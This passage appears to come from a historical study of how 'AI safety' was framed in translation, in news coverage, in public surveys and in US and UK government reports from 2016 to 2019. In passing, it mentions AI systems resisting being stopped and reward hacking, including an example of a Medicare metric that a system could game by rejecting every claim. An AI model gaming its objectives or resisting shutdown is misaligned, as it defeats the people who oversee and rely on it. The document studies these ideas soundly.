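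OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-2 could cause human extinction, and linked the model to that sense of "AI safety" only indirectly. Clark told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one with GPT-2. The announcement also quoted OpenAI's Charter, which had predicted that "safety and security concerns" would lead the company to publish less. Because the phrase covered both kinds of concern, OpenAI did not have to say which applied to GPT-2.

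"Security" describes misuse better than "safety" does, but not perfectly. Lin and colleagues define AI security as an AI system's resistance to attacks on its data, algorithms or operation. A spammer using GPT-2 would not have needed to attack the model, and the people needing protection would have been those who received the spam. Misuse was therefore a third concern, which only a broad sense of "AI safety" could include.

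### One Chinese word for both

English speakers can choose between "safety" and "security", as the British government did when it later renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Context often makes the meaning clear, since traffic *anquan* is about accidents and national *anquan* is largely about enemies. When the subject is AI, the meaning is often unclear, so translators have to make a distinction that the Chinese authors did not.

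In its English version, the Chinese State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (July 2017) calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development" of AI and for "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. The Chinese text uses the same word, *anquan*, for both "safe" and "security", though an English reader might take the first phrase to be about accidents and the second about spies.

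Titles and headings vary in the same way. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of a Chinese white paper on AI standards, uses the heading "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". CSET translated the title of a related paper from the following year as *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published its own white paper on AI *anquan* in 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) calls it the "AI Security White Paper", but the paper covers far more than defence against attackers. The risks it lists include hacking, leaks of private data, biased training data, algorithms that nobody can explain, unemployment and threats to the political system. The English text makes one concern look like two by proposing "safety supervision pilots" for self-driving vehicles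 and other products, then warning that immature self-driving technology may cause "security incidents".

Counting how often "AI safety" appears in English translations is therefore a poor way to judge whether Chinese institutions cared about it, because a search for the phrase could miss CAICT's discussion of faulty algorithms. But replacing "security" with "safety" throughout would mislead readers, because CAICT also used *anquan* for things AI could help the state do, including censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. Brundage and colleagues had listed automated surveillance to suppress dissent as a malicious use of AI.

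## How the press framed long-term risk and what the public believed

Few people outside governments and research institutes read white papers on AI. Most learned about its dangers from the news, where reporters had to write stories about a machine that did not yet exist. Scholars of journalism call this framing. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) uses Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which framing means selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out, so as to suggest what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it.

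The Christian Science Monitor, for example, ran its report on Elon Musk's 2015 research grants under a headline about stopping a "robot uprising". The headline portrayed machines as having a will of their own and did not mention the researchers.

### Four common stories

The robot uprising was the most familiar frame. According to the Royal Society's December 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, many British news outlets illustrated discussions of AI safety with the Terminator. "AI safety" was the Royal Society's term for the subject. The articles did not necessarily use it, and the Monitor's headline did not.

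In July 2017 newspapers framed a minor result from Facebook the same way. Facebook researchers had trained programs to bargain with each other, and because the training did not reward proper English, the programs drifted into a repetitive shorthand. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted programs that could bargain with people. Several newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, who had worked on the project, called such coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

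That month the press also reported a quarrel between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that "we are summoning the demon". On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of human civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. He complained that people would not react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. Eight days later, Zuckerberg answered a question about Musk's warnings in a live video. He called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" and said that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Musk replied on Twitter that they had talked about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

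The remarks that made headlines did not include the phrase "AI safety". Zuckerberg described safety as a benefit of AI, because self-driving cars might crash less often. Readers learned that two billionaires disagreed, but they learned very little about what either expected a superintelligent machine to do.

Reporters had a practical reason to like the quarrel. One famous man insulting another was an event they could report, and the risk of human extinction offered few others. Chuan and colleagues classed 61 per cent of the articles they studied as episodic, meaning that they presented a particular event or example. Articles about threats were more often thematic than other articles were, meaning that they discussed AI in a wider context.

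In other articles, an expert told a frightened public to calm down. Oren Etzioni presented his survey of AI researchers this way in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, under a headline that began with "No". This framing contrasts the public with the experts, so it fits poorly when the experts disagree. Stuart Russell, whom Etzioni had surveyed, disagreed with him in a reply written with Allan Dafoe, under a title that began with "Yes".

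In sober explainers, writers tried to set out the argument itself. An early example is the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published in December 2014, when comments by Musk and Stephen Hawking had the media "buzzing". It starts with a survey of leading AI scientists, who strongly expected that machines able to do most human jobs would arrive this century but thought it very hard to predict when. The title uses the word "threat" rather than "safety".

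Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which Vox published on 21 December 2018, was much longer. Piper worked through questions a doubtful reader might ask, from what AI is to how worried people should be, and explained how a machine could do enormous harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Piper did use "AI safety", for the work of preventing such a catastrophe. The phrase plausibly appeared here because the writer had room to explain it, though a handful of examples can't establish a rule. This pattern also fits Brigitte Nerlich's finding that English-language newspapers began to use the phrase heavily only after ChatGPT's release.

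### Thirty years of the New York Times

These examples show that the frames existed, but not how common they were. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure this in the New York Times. From more than three million articles published between 1986 and mid-2016, they extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its outlook, on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. They also ticked any that applied from a list of hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare or losing control of powerful systems.

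Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. Both kinds of coverage grew very quickly after 2009. "Doomsday" was among the newspaper's keywords most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015, but so were "driverless vehicles" and "cloud computing".

Fear of losing control more than tripled as a share of AI articles since the 1980s, but it started from a very low level. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and they counted a mention if just one of the three workers ticked the item. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were wrongly included. Requiring two ticks removed those errors but lost 41 per cent of the correct paragraphs. If the rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 190 of the 231 mentions were real.

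One quoted example, from 2009, describes computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. The newspaper was therefore reporting worry from inside the field years before Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

The study's list of concerns included jobs, weapons and machines without morals, but not algorithmic bias. The study therefore can't show whether stories about loss of control displaced stories about biased software, as Kate Crawford feared.

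### Other counts in America and Britain

Chuan and colleagues studied a random sample of 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, published in five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018. Trained students coded each article for its topics, its sources and the risks and benefits it discussed. The main topic was business and the economy in 143 articles, science and technology in 96, and threats from AI in 34. People from companies appeared as sources in 65 per cent of the articles, and scientists in 29 per cent.

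The paper's main finding on tone is that newspapers discussed benefits more often than risks, in 53 per cent of articles against 48 per cent. But its breakdown of the same sample counts 195 articles with benefits and 188 with risks, so it is safer to call the two about even. Ethics came up in 8 per cent of articles in 2017 and 27 per cent in 2018, when discussion of threats was also at its highest.

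Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article described a risk. Journalists were fairly concrete about misuse, lost jobs, privacy and AI's technical shortcomings, but vaguer about threats to human existence. For example, an article might explain which jobs a warehouse robot would replace, then mention in its last sentence that some people feared the end of humanity.

*From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a University of Delaware thesis, found that the two most common frames for AI in three newspapers and on a cable news network were "social progress" and "Pandora's box", in which a science escapes its makers' control. Most items still portrayed AI positively.

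In December 2018, the Reuters Institute at Oxford published Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream outlets in Britain. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A follow-up, *Academic Sourcing in News Coverage of AI* (2019), puts the university share at about 17 per cent.

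Brennen and Nielsen thought the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims and paid little attention to what governments might do. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and competition between countries, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. In related work, the same team argued that journalists led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies able to solve nearly any problem. This idea resembled superintelligence but was optimistic, and the articles usually linked it to something for sale.

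*Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Maskal, 2020) covers the longest period, from 1956 to 2018. Garvey and Maskal used a Google program to score the emotional tone of news coverage and found no support for the claim that it was negative. Tone is a poor measure of framing, though, and Fast and Horvitz had used human readers partly because sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism. A program might give a high score to the sentence "Investors love the brilliant new system, which will replace every driver in the city," which a driver would read as bad news.

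### Was the coverage alarmist?

Many researchers believed that press coverage of advanced AI was alarmist. Viktoriya Krakovna, who worked on long-term safety, had said this of most articles on the subject. Garvey and Maskal named this belief "Terminator Syndrome" because people who blame public fear on films and hostile journalists may give up on talking to the public. If researchers avoid reporters for this reason, companies will dominate the public conversation even more.

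The complaint is wrong about the average article. The studies used different newspapers, periods and methods, and none found that coverage was mainly frightening. The typical article in 2018 was about something a company had done.

But the studies analysed words, while the researchers' complaint was largely about pictures, so the studies were likely to miss the problem. *Scary Robots*, a British survey from 2019 by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, notes that tabloids often put the Terminator beside quite harmless AI news. If a newspaper runs a photograph of a metal skeleton with red eyes above a pleasant report about software that reads X-rays, a coder who sees only the text will record an optimistic article.

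The American studies also include very little tabloid coverage. Fast and Horvitz used one serious newspaper. Chuan and colleagues sampled from a collection in which the New York Times supplied 1,475 articles, more than the other four newspapers together, and the New York Post supplied 14. A proportional sample of 399 would include two or three articles from the Post.

The number of articles about losing control of AI can also grow while their share of AI coverage stays the same. If 5 per cent of a newspaper's AI articles are about losing control, a paper that prints 100 AI articles a year will run five of them, which a reader could easily miss. If it prints 1,000 a year some years later, it will run 50, or almost one a week. Readers may also remember stories about a robot uprising for longer than stories about product launches, though none of these studies measured memory.

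The researchers were right that frightening and badly explained stories about AI were easy to find, but they would have been wrong to think such stories made up most of the coverage. The evidence better supports criticizing the coverage for the vagueness that Chuan and colleagues measured. Someone could read several times a year that AI threatened humanity without ever reading why.

Some of this came from outside the press. Cave and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who wrote in 2016 that over-enthusiastic predictions by some AI professionals had "excited, and sometimes terrified, journalists and commentators". Musk himself described robots killing people in the street when he spoke to the governors.

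The complaint that news coverage spreads fear of AI has continued beyond this period. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, write of a "news-driven spread" of fear. They may have a better case than earlier critics, since a global study of headlines, cited in *The guarded engagement loop*, found that most were neutral but that more of the rest were negative than positive.

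### The Royal Society on stories about AI

The Royal Society's report came out of four workshops the society held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. They concluded that stories about AI in the English-speaking West tended to give it a human body and to be either wildly hopeful or wildly gloomy. The society's announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction.

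The report attributes the Terminator's popularity mostly to economics. Outlets that depend on advertising need clicks, and an editor with ten minutes to illustrate an article will choose a picture that everyone recognises. Stories also need conflict, and a story where AI works perfectly and everyone is content is hard to make interesting.

The Royal Society worried that false fears could "misdirect public debate" away from problems that already existed, such as biased decisions, privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. Critics of Bostrom and Musk made a similar complaint about distraction, but the Royal Society's concerned film-makers and editors. The report also warned that fear could lead governments to over-regulate AI or people to reject useful products.

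In one of the report's case studies, however, some workshop participants who knew the history of nuclear power said that public fear had been partly helpful, because it pushed the people who built and ran reactors to make safety part of their working culture. This suggests that an exaggerated fear of AI might also have had useful results. The comparison is limited because, as the report notes, nuclear technology had a far more destructive record than AI, and engineers could study Windscale and Chernobyl to see what had gone wrong.

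The society described the report as an account of the workshops, not a systematic review. The report's remark about the Terminator is therefore the impression of people who knew the subject, not the result of a count of pictures.

### Famous people and the missing experts

Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, examined who publicly warned about AI from 2014 to 2018. Many were people with great reputations in other fields, such as Hawking in physics and Musk in business. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because they extended their authority to a subject on which their knowledge was questionable. In Galanos's account, they and the press built up the idea of AI as an existential threat, and the idea then reached policy documents in Europe and the United States, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

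On 1 May 2014, soon after *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, reached cinemas, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in The Independent that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". A history of these warnings on a University of Nottingham blog treats the article as an early landmark. Hawking was a physicist, and newspapers had little reason beyond his fame to seek his opinion on machine learning.

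But one of the other three was the AI researcher Stuart Russell, so experts were present in the debate, even if newspapers gave them less prominence than celebrities. The article was also more balanced than its most quoted line. In another passage, which the Royal Society uses as an example of extreme hope, the four scientists imagined AI helping to end war, disease and poverty.

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes Hawking and Musk as popularisers of doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge". That is a fair reason to distrust them on how a neural network works, but it matters less on what a very capable machine would do to society, a question programmers have no special training to answer either. The objection about expertise also applies to people who played down the risk. Zuckerberg could program, but he was no more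 a researcher on advanced AI than Musk was, and he owned a company that depended on the technology.

### What Americans thought in June 2018

The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to select convenient findings afterwards. The institute was known for its work on human extinction, so the questionnaire covered distant risks that a commercial pollster might have left out.

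After reading a short explanation of AI, 41 per cent of respondents supported developing it and 22 per cent opposed it, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary. An overwhelming majority thought that people should manage AI and robots carefully. These answers are compatible, because someone can support developing AI and still want it managed carefully.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person. Respondents were more pessimistic about this. Twelve per cent expected its effect on humanity to be extremely bad, possibly including extinction, and another 22 per cent expected it to be bad on balance, while 26 per cent expected it to be good or extremely good.

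The 12 per cent measures something different from the 5 per cent in the 2016 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. It is the share of Americans who chose the worst answer as the outcome they expected, while the 5 per cent is the probability that the typical researcher gave that outcome, and that researcher might well have expected something much better.

The median American also gave a 54 per cent chance that such machines would exist by 2028. AI researchers had given a similar achievement even odds by about 2061. In 2018 the gap looked like evidence that films had misled the public, but Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecast is much closer to the public's answer than to the researchers'. The public may have been lucky, because people who have no idea how likely something is often answer about 50 per cent.

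On more immediate harms, the survey listed 13 challenges in governing AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that respondents considered all of them important for governments and companies to manage. They gave the highest priority to preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties, stopping the spread of fake and harmful content, preventing cyber attacks and protecting personal data. The list also included fairness in hiring and criminal justice, and a decent standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation, but neither was among the top four.

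Those priorities resemble the news of the previous months more than *The Terminator*. The Cambridge Analytica affair had broken only three months earlier. Even so, respondents could rate every problem highly because they did not have to take money from one to spend it on another, and few people will tell a pollster that fair hiring is unimportant.

### What Britons thought

Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel that a market research company ran for the BBC, and weighted the answers to match the population. Of the respondents, 85 per cent had heard of AI. When respondents described it in their own words, 42 per cent gave a plausible account of computers doing things like learning or making decisions, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Nearly 8 per cent expressed anxiety instead of describing AI, often in a single word such as "creepy".

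The survey then presented eight unlabelled statements about what AI might do, four intended as hopes and four as fears. The table shows the percentage of respondents who had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, felt concerned about it, felt excited about it, and thought it likely to come true. Respondents answered the last three questions on a ten-point scale, and the table counts only answers near the ends of the scale.

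| AI might... | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make us rely too much on machines and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 |
| make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 |
| strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 |
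| please us so well that we prefer its company to people's | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 |
| transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
| become the perfect friend | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 |
| enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 |

Respondents expressed more concern than excitement about six of the eight narratives about AI, including two that Cave and colleagues had counted as hopes, that AI could be a perfect friend and that it could make weapons smarter. The fear that AI would replace people was the best known of the eight and among the most worrying.

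The wording makes two of these results hard to interpret. The statement about jobs also mentions relationships, socialising and reliance on machines, so someone who ticked "concerned" may have been thinking of a grandchild's phone use. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that they blurred this statement with the one about preferring AI's company. The statement about computers becoming "more powerful than us" was meant to represent an uprising, but it doesn't mention rebellion, harm or death. A respondent thinking of chess programs could have called it likely without expecting any catastrophe, so the 30 per cent who called it likely can't be read as the share who feared extinction.

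None of the eight statements was about bias. Cave and colleagues thought that people who imagined AI as a robot might worry about "gun-toting killer robots" instead of biased algorithms, but their survey could not show whether this had happened.

The much gloomier British results are not directly comparable with the American ones, because Americans were judging the development of AI in general, while Britons were reacting to statements about living forever and becoming part machine. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) put the same questions to 10,005 people in eight countries and still found national differences in how often people saw AI in each of the four ways named in the title, so neither the American nor the British results can stand for world opinion.

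### From headlines to beliefs

The content studies and the surveys do not, even taken together, show that one caused the other. Chuan and colleagues expressly did not assume this. Fast and Horvitz came closer, since they used the New York Times as a stand-in for public opinion. To check that this was reasonable, they trained a program to recognise fear of losing control and applied it to five years of posts on the discussion site Reddit. The fear rose there much as it had in the newspaper. But the similar trends do not show which influenced the other, because Reddit users may have been responding to the newspaper, or both may have been responding to Hawking and to progress in AI.

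Companies' announcements dominated British news about AI in 2018, yet people were more concerned than excited about most of the statements in the survey. This does not fit well with the simplest theory of media effects, that people adopt the tone of what they read. Their concern may have come from films or from their own working lives. They may also have read the announcements and disliked them, because an executive's promise of automation can sound like a threat to an employee. In the survey, 62 per cent felt unable to influence how AI developed, and some added that "politicians and business never listen".

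There is little direct evidence that the Terminator shaped public beliefs either. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 14 mentioned any kind of fiction and two named *The Terminator*. Given how much tabloids pushed the idea of computers becoming more powerful than us, Cave and colleagues were also surprised that fewer people in lower social grades (39 per cent) than in higher grades (47 per cent) had heard of it. These findings are weak evidence against the influence of fiction or tabloids, because people seldom remember where they got an idea and the survey did not record which newspapers they read.

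Because readers choose their newspapers, comparing the fears of different papers' readers can't show whether coverage caused them. If 60 per cent of a tabloid's readers feared AI and 40 per cent of another newspaper's did, the tabloid might have frightened its readers or attracted people who were already fearful. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to question the same people before and after an event such as the Musk and Zuckerberg quarrel, or assign people articles at random. Hoes and Gilardi used random assignment in 2024 and found that headlines about existential threats slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for such harm. Readers who saw a picture of a Terminator above an article in 2017 could not compare it with ChatGPT, so they may have reacted differently.

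## How governments used the term from 2016 to 2019

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the House of Commons each published a report on artificial intelligence. Over the next three years the House of Lords, two members of Congress, the California legislature, an expert group in Brussels and the member countries of the OECD also took positions on it. When these bodies wrote about safety, they mostly meant accidents, but most had also encountered the argument about extinction and had to decide how to respond.

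### A workshop in Pittsburgh

The White House report followed five public workshops that the president's science office held with outside hosts between May and July 2016. The workshop on 28 June, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, dealt with safety and control, as did a technical meeting the day before. Carnegie Mellon's *Public Workshop on Safety and Control for AI* (2016) gives the programme for both days, which shows where officials got their idea of safety.

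Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei both spoke on the technical day. Amodei and his colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the same month. The speakers on the public day were university researchers, officials and engineers, including an engineer from Uber and Michael Littman, the computer scientist who made the airbag comparison. None of them represented an institute concerned with extinction.

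The National Science and Technology Council used the workshop's vocabulary in its report. It quoted all five cleaning-robot problems from Amodei and colleagues' paper and reduced them to one question, how to give intelligent machines common sense. It also repeated the workshop's advice that AI researchers should learn from people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. The Council said that engineering fields begin as a craft practised by talented amateurs, then become commercial and rely on rules of thumb, and later acquire established theory and trained professionals. It considered machine learning still partly an art, and therefore recommended that AI and safety professionals work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

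Roman Yampolskiy had coined nearly the same phrase in 2010. The phrase also appears in a submission that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, sent to the White House that summer, according to extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The association wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, but it considered loss of control of an AI system "no different" from loss of control of any other autonomous system. Yampolskiy had thought superintelligence was different, because it might be impossible to recover from a single failure. The Council's recommendation used the name but left out this concern about superintelligence.

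### What the White House wrote about superintelligence

The Council described the intelligence explosion briefly and neutrally, then described a "dystopian vision" in which people are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It traced this vision to science fiction and to recent statements by influential industry leaders. It added that many researchers expected machines that would work well as assistants and teammates, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". In a covering letter, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer said machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

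Yet the same paragraph recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring. MIRI quoted this recommendation at the top of its response and called the result "very promising". A sceptic could just as fairly have quoted the words "little impact" from the same paragraph.

The promise is harder to find in the Council's numbered recommendations. In Recommendation 13, the Council asked for "basic and long-term AI research", by which it meant research that takes too long to pay off for companies to fund it. The research plan published with the report was more specific. A short passage on long-term safety and value alignment called for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during testing and to have them learn what people value. The US government therefore did ask for work on the problem that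 worried MIRI, but in a technical plan rather than in the report that most people read.

The Council had also asked researchers how officials could tell that general AI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer. The first was success at broader tasks, such as a robot doing all of a household's routine cleaning as well as a person. The second was a single method replacing several specialised ones. The third was a solution to particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

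The Council recommended that officials monitor such milestones at home and abroad and that companies tell the government when one was near. It also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. General-purpose language models can now do all the language tasks in the Council's example, so AI has largely passed the type of milestone that researchers mentioned most often.

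In a Wired interview that MIRI quoted, President Barack Obama saw "some prudence" in watching for signs that general intelligence was approaching, but he was relaxed about the timing. If it took 30 or 50 years to arrive, he thought, later generations would notice it approaching and work out what to do.

### What people told the White House

The White House's request for comments that summer drew 161 responses. MIRI published extracts from those that discussed long-term risk, so the extracts show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

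Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, listed four topics on which research could begin. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also among Amodei and colleagues' five problems. The other two were interruptibility (removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped) and value learning (working out what people want when they don't say so and don't always act rationally).

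Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI also wanted public money for research on aligning AI with its users' values, so that the field could address the problem early. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and that narrow AI should proceed without it.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied that fears of rogue AI assumed that machines could become sentient, an assumption Bostrom's argument did not make. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a better case. Nobody had measured the risk, so Hagemann thought officials should not speak as if they knew it existed. He thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", but he also quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's call to support AI safety research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence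 wanted research on safety engineering, but wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence.

X, the research company formerly called Google X, endorsed the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, including the two on Bostrom's list, as the right ones for making "better and safer real-world products". X had products to sell and Bostrom was worried about extinction, but both could ask for some of the same research. An official who used "safety" in the accident sense could therefore give both part of what they wanted without deciding who was right about the future.

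### Would the right policy be the same either way?

The Council wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. In its view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding some longer-term research.

The reasoning is sound if its premise is true, since a government that would do the same thing in either case doesn't need to settle an argument about superintelligence. Bostrom's list gives the premise some support, because he thought the fears were justified and half of the list was in the paper the Council quoted. Hiring technical experts, which the Council also suggested, would help with either kind of risk too.

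But two governments can do the same things to very different extents. Suppose that research on controlling superintelligent machines costs 100 million dollars a year and prevents an average of 20 billion dollars' worth of harm a year if the fears are justified, but none if they are baseless. A government certain that the fears were baseless would spend nothing. One that saw a 1 per cent chance that they were justified would expect to prevent 200 million dollars' worth of harm a year, twice the cost, so it should fund the research. These figures are invented, and nobody in 2016 could have supplied real ones, but they show that the argument can fail even if the fears are probably wrong.

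The two cases also call for different methods. At the Pittsburgh workshop, Andrew Moore had recommended extensive testing for bad outcomes. In a submission for MIRI, Andrew Critch wrote that building something to see what happens was useful for the present but unsuitable for the final development of superintelligent machines. He wanted researchers to develop a theory for reasoning about such a machine before anyone switched it on, even for a test. A government that thought the fears were justified would therefore have needed to fund some theoretical work that a maker of cleaning robots could do without.

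The two governments would also want AI to advance at different speeds. The Council wanted more federal money for AI research in general, and it quoted the White House economist Jason Furman's remark that the biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Faster progress would be welcome if superintelligence were impossible, but it would leave less time to prepare if superintelligence were possible and dangerous.

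The argument is weakest on timing. The Council limited it to the near and medium term, which assumes that the government can change course once the danger is clearer. But the Council cited a review in which technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also reported that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety research is equally slow and a reliable warning comes at most ten years ahead, researchers would have to start at least five years before the warning.

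The Council partly recognised this, since it asked for milestones and some longer-term research. A government would adopt those policies if it thought the fears might be right, which is why the Council could only call the two sets of policies "almost exactly" the same. Its argument was a good reason to begin with problems that everyone accepted, but a poor reason to let the possibility of superintelligence have little effect on policy, especially on how much to spend and how soon. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2026 falls well within the 20 years that the covering letter had treated as safe.

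### HAL 9000 in Congress

Will Hurd and Robin Kelly's House Subcommittee on Information Technology held three hearings on AI in 2018. Witnesses at the last one, on 18 April, used "safety" in several ways (transcript in *Game Changers*, 2018).

Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher on cybersecurity, said that AI safety "conjures up notions of Terminator" and of machines taking over the world. He said the subject was often far subtler in practice, "though the risk is still quite severe". He thought researchers had barely begun to explore it. Jack Clark of OpenAI defined safety as the ability to offer guarantees about how AI systems work and behave. That definition could apply to a driverless car or a superintelligence, as could the safety language in the Charter OpenAI published the same month. Gary Shapiro, who represented the consumer technology industry, mostly spoke of safety as a benefit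 AI would bring, such as fewer road deaths.

Darrell Issa, a Republican from California, played a recording of the shutdown of HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001*. He used it to argue for transparency. He was concerned that HAL did not have to answer questions honestly, and he wanted algorithms that people could question and diagnose.

In another exchange, Hurd asked how to choose the winner of a competition to improve a government programme such as Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older Americans. Clark warned that if the organisers picked the wrong goal, competitors would work towards it mindlessly. He then suggested measuring how far each entry cut the time a person spent getting through the system. He couldn't think of anything too bad that would result, but he advised the subcommittee to analyse the goal before setting it. His suggested measure was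 itself open to reward hacking, because a program that instantly rejected every claim would score very well.

Hurd also asked when AI systems would handle more general tasks. Terah Lyons, who by then ran the Partnership on AI, gave Congress a personal estimate of "probably decades". Lyons had been executive secretary of the group that wrote the White House report, which made a similar forecast.

In their September paper, Hurd and Kelly listed four challenges: workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use. They did not add AI safety as a fifth, although Buchanan had warned about it. They used examples only from narrow AI, and cited testimony from Oren Etzioni and others that more general systems were still underdeveloped.

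Hurd and Kelly did mention safety in their advice on regulation. They wanted officials to check first whether existing rules already covered a risk to the public. They also wanted the government to have a widely accepted standard for measuring "the safety and security of AI products and applications" before it made any new rules, and said the National Institute of Standards and Technology could help develop one. Requiring a standard first would work for a car's brakes, because engineers can agree on stopping distances. For a danger that nobody knew how to measure, the requirement could delay action, and it would give companies that disliked regulation a reason to keep disagreeing about the standard.

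President Donald Trump's executive order of February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, took a similar approach. Its main purpose was to keep the United States ahead. It called for fewer barriers to the safe testing and use of AI and told the standards institute to plan federal work on standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy systems, but it did not discuss superintelligence.

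### The House of Lords and the evidence it set aside

In its October 2016 report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, the Commons science and technology committee treated safety mainly as a matter of checking that systems work as intended. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate AI as a whole, and wanted a standing commission to study AI's effects and propose principles.

The House of Lords set up its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. The 13 peers received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses before publishing *AI in the UK* in April 2018. In the summary, they wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

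The peers had several reasons for this view. They limited the report to narrow AI, except where they stated otherwise, because that was where the progress had been. On AGI they found "little to no progress", citing Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford. They had also commissioned a history of British AI policy, which described how optimism had repeatedly led to disappointment. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill had doubted that anyone would build a general-purpose system in the twentieth century, a judgement the history called "arguably prescient". This record was a good reason to distrust confident promises about AI, but failures before 2000 were weak evidence about what deep learning would achieve after 2018.

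The peers also reported complaints from AI researchers and witnesses connected with AI development, who said that Hollywood and sensational journalism had made the public too negative about AI, and that remote threats such as superintelligence were distracting people from immediate problems. Some feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. People who develop AI had an interest in calming the public, though that doesn't make them wrong. The peers also included the opposite complaint, that researchers seeking grants exaggerated what AI could do.

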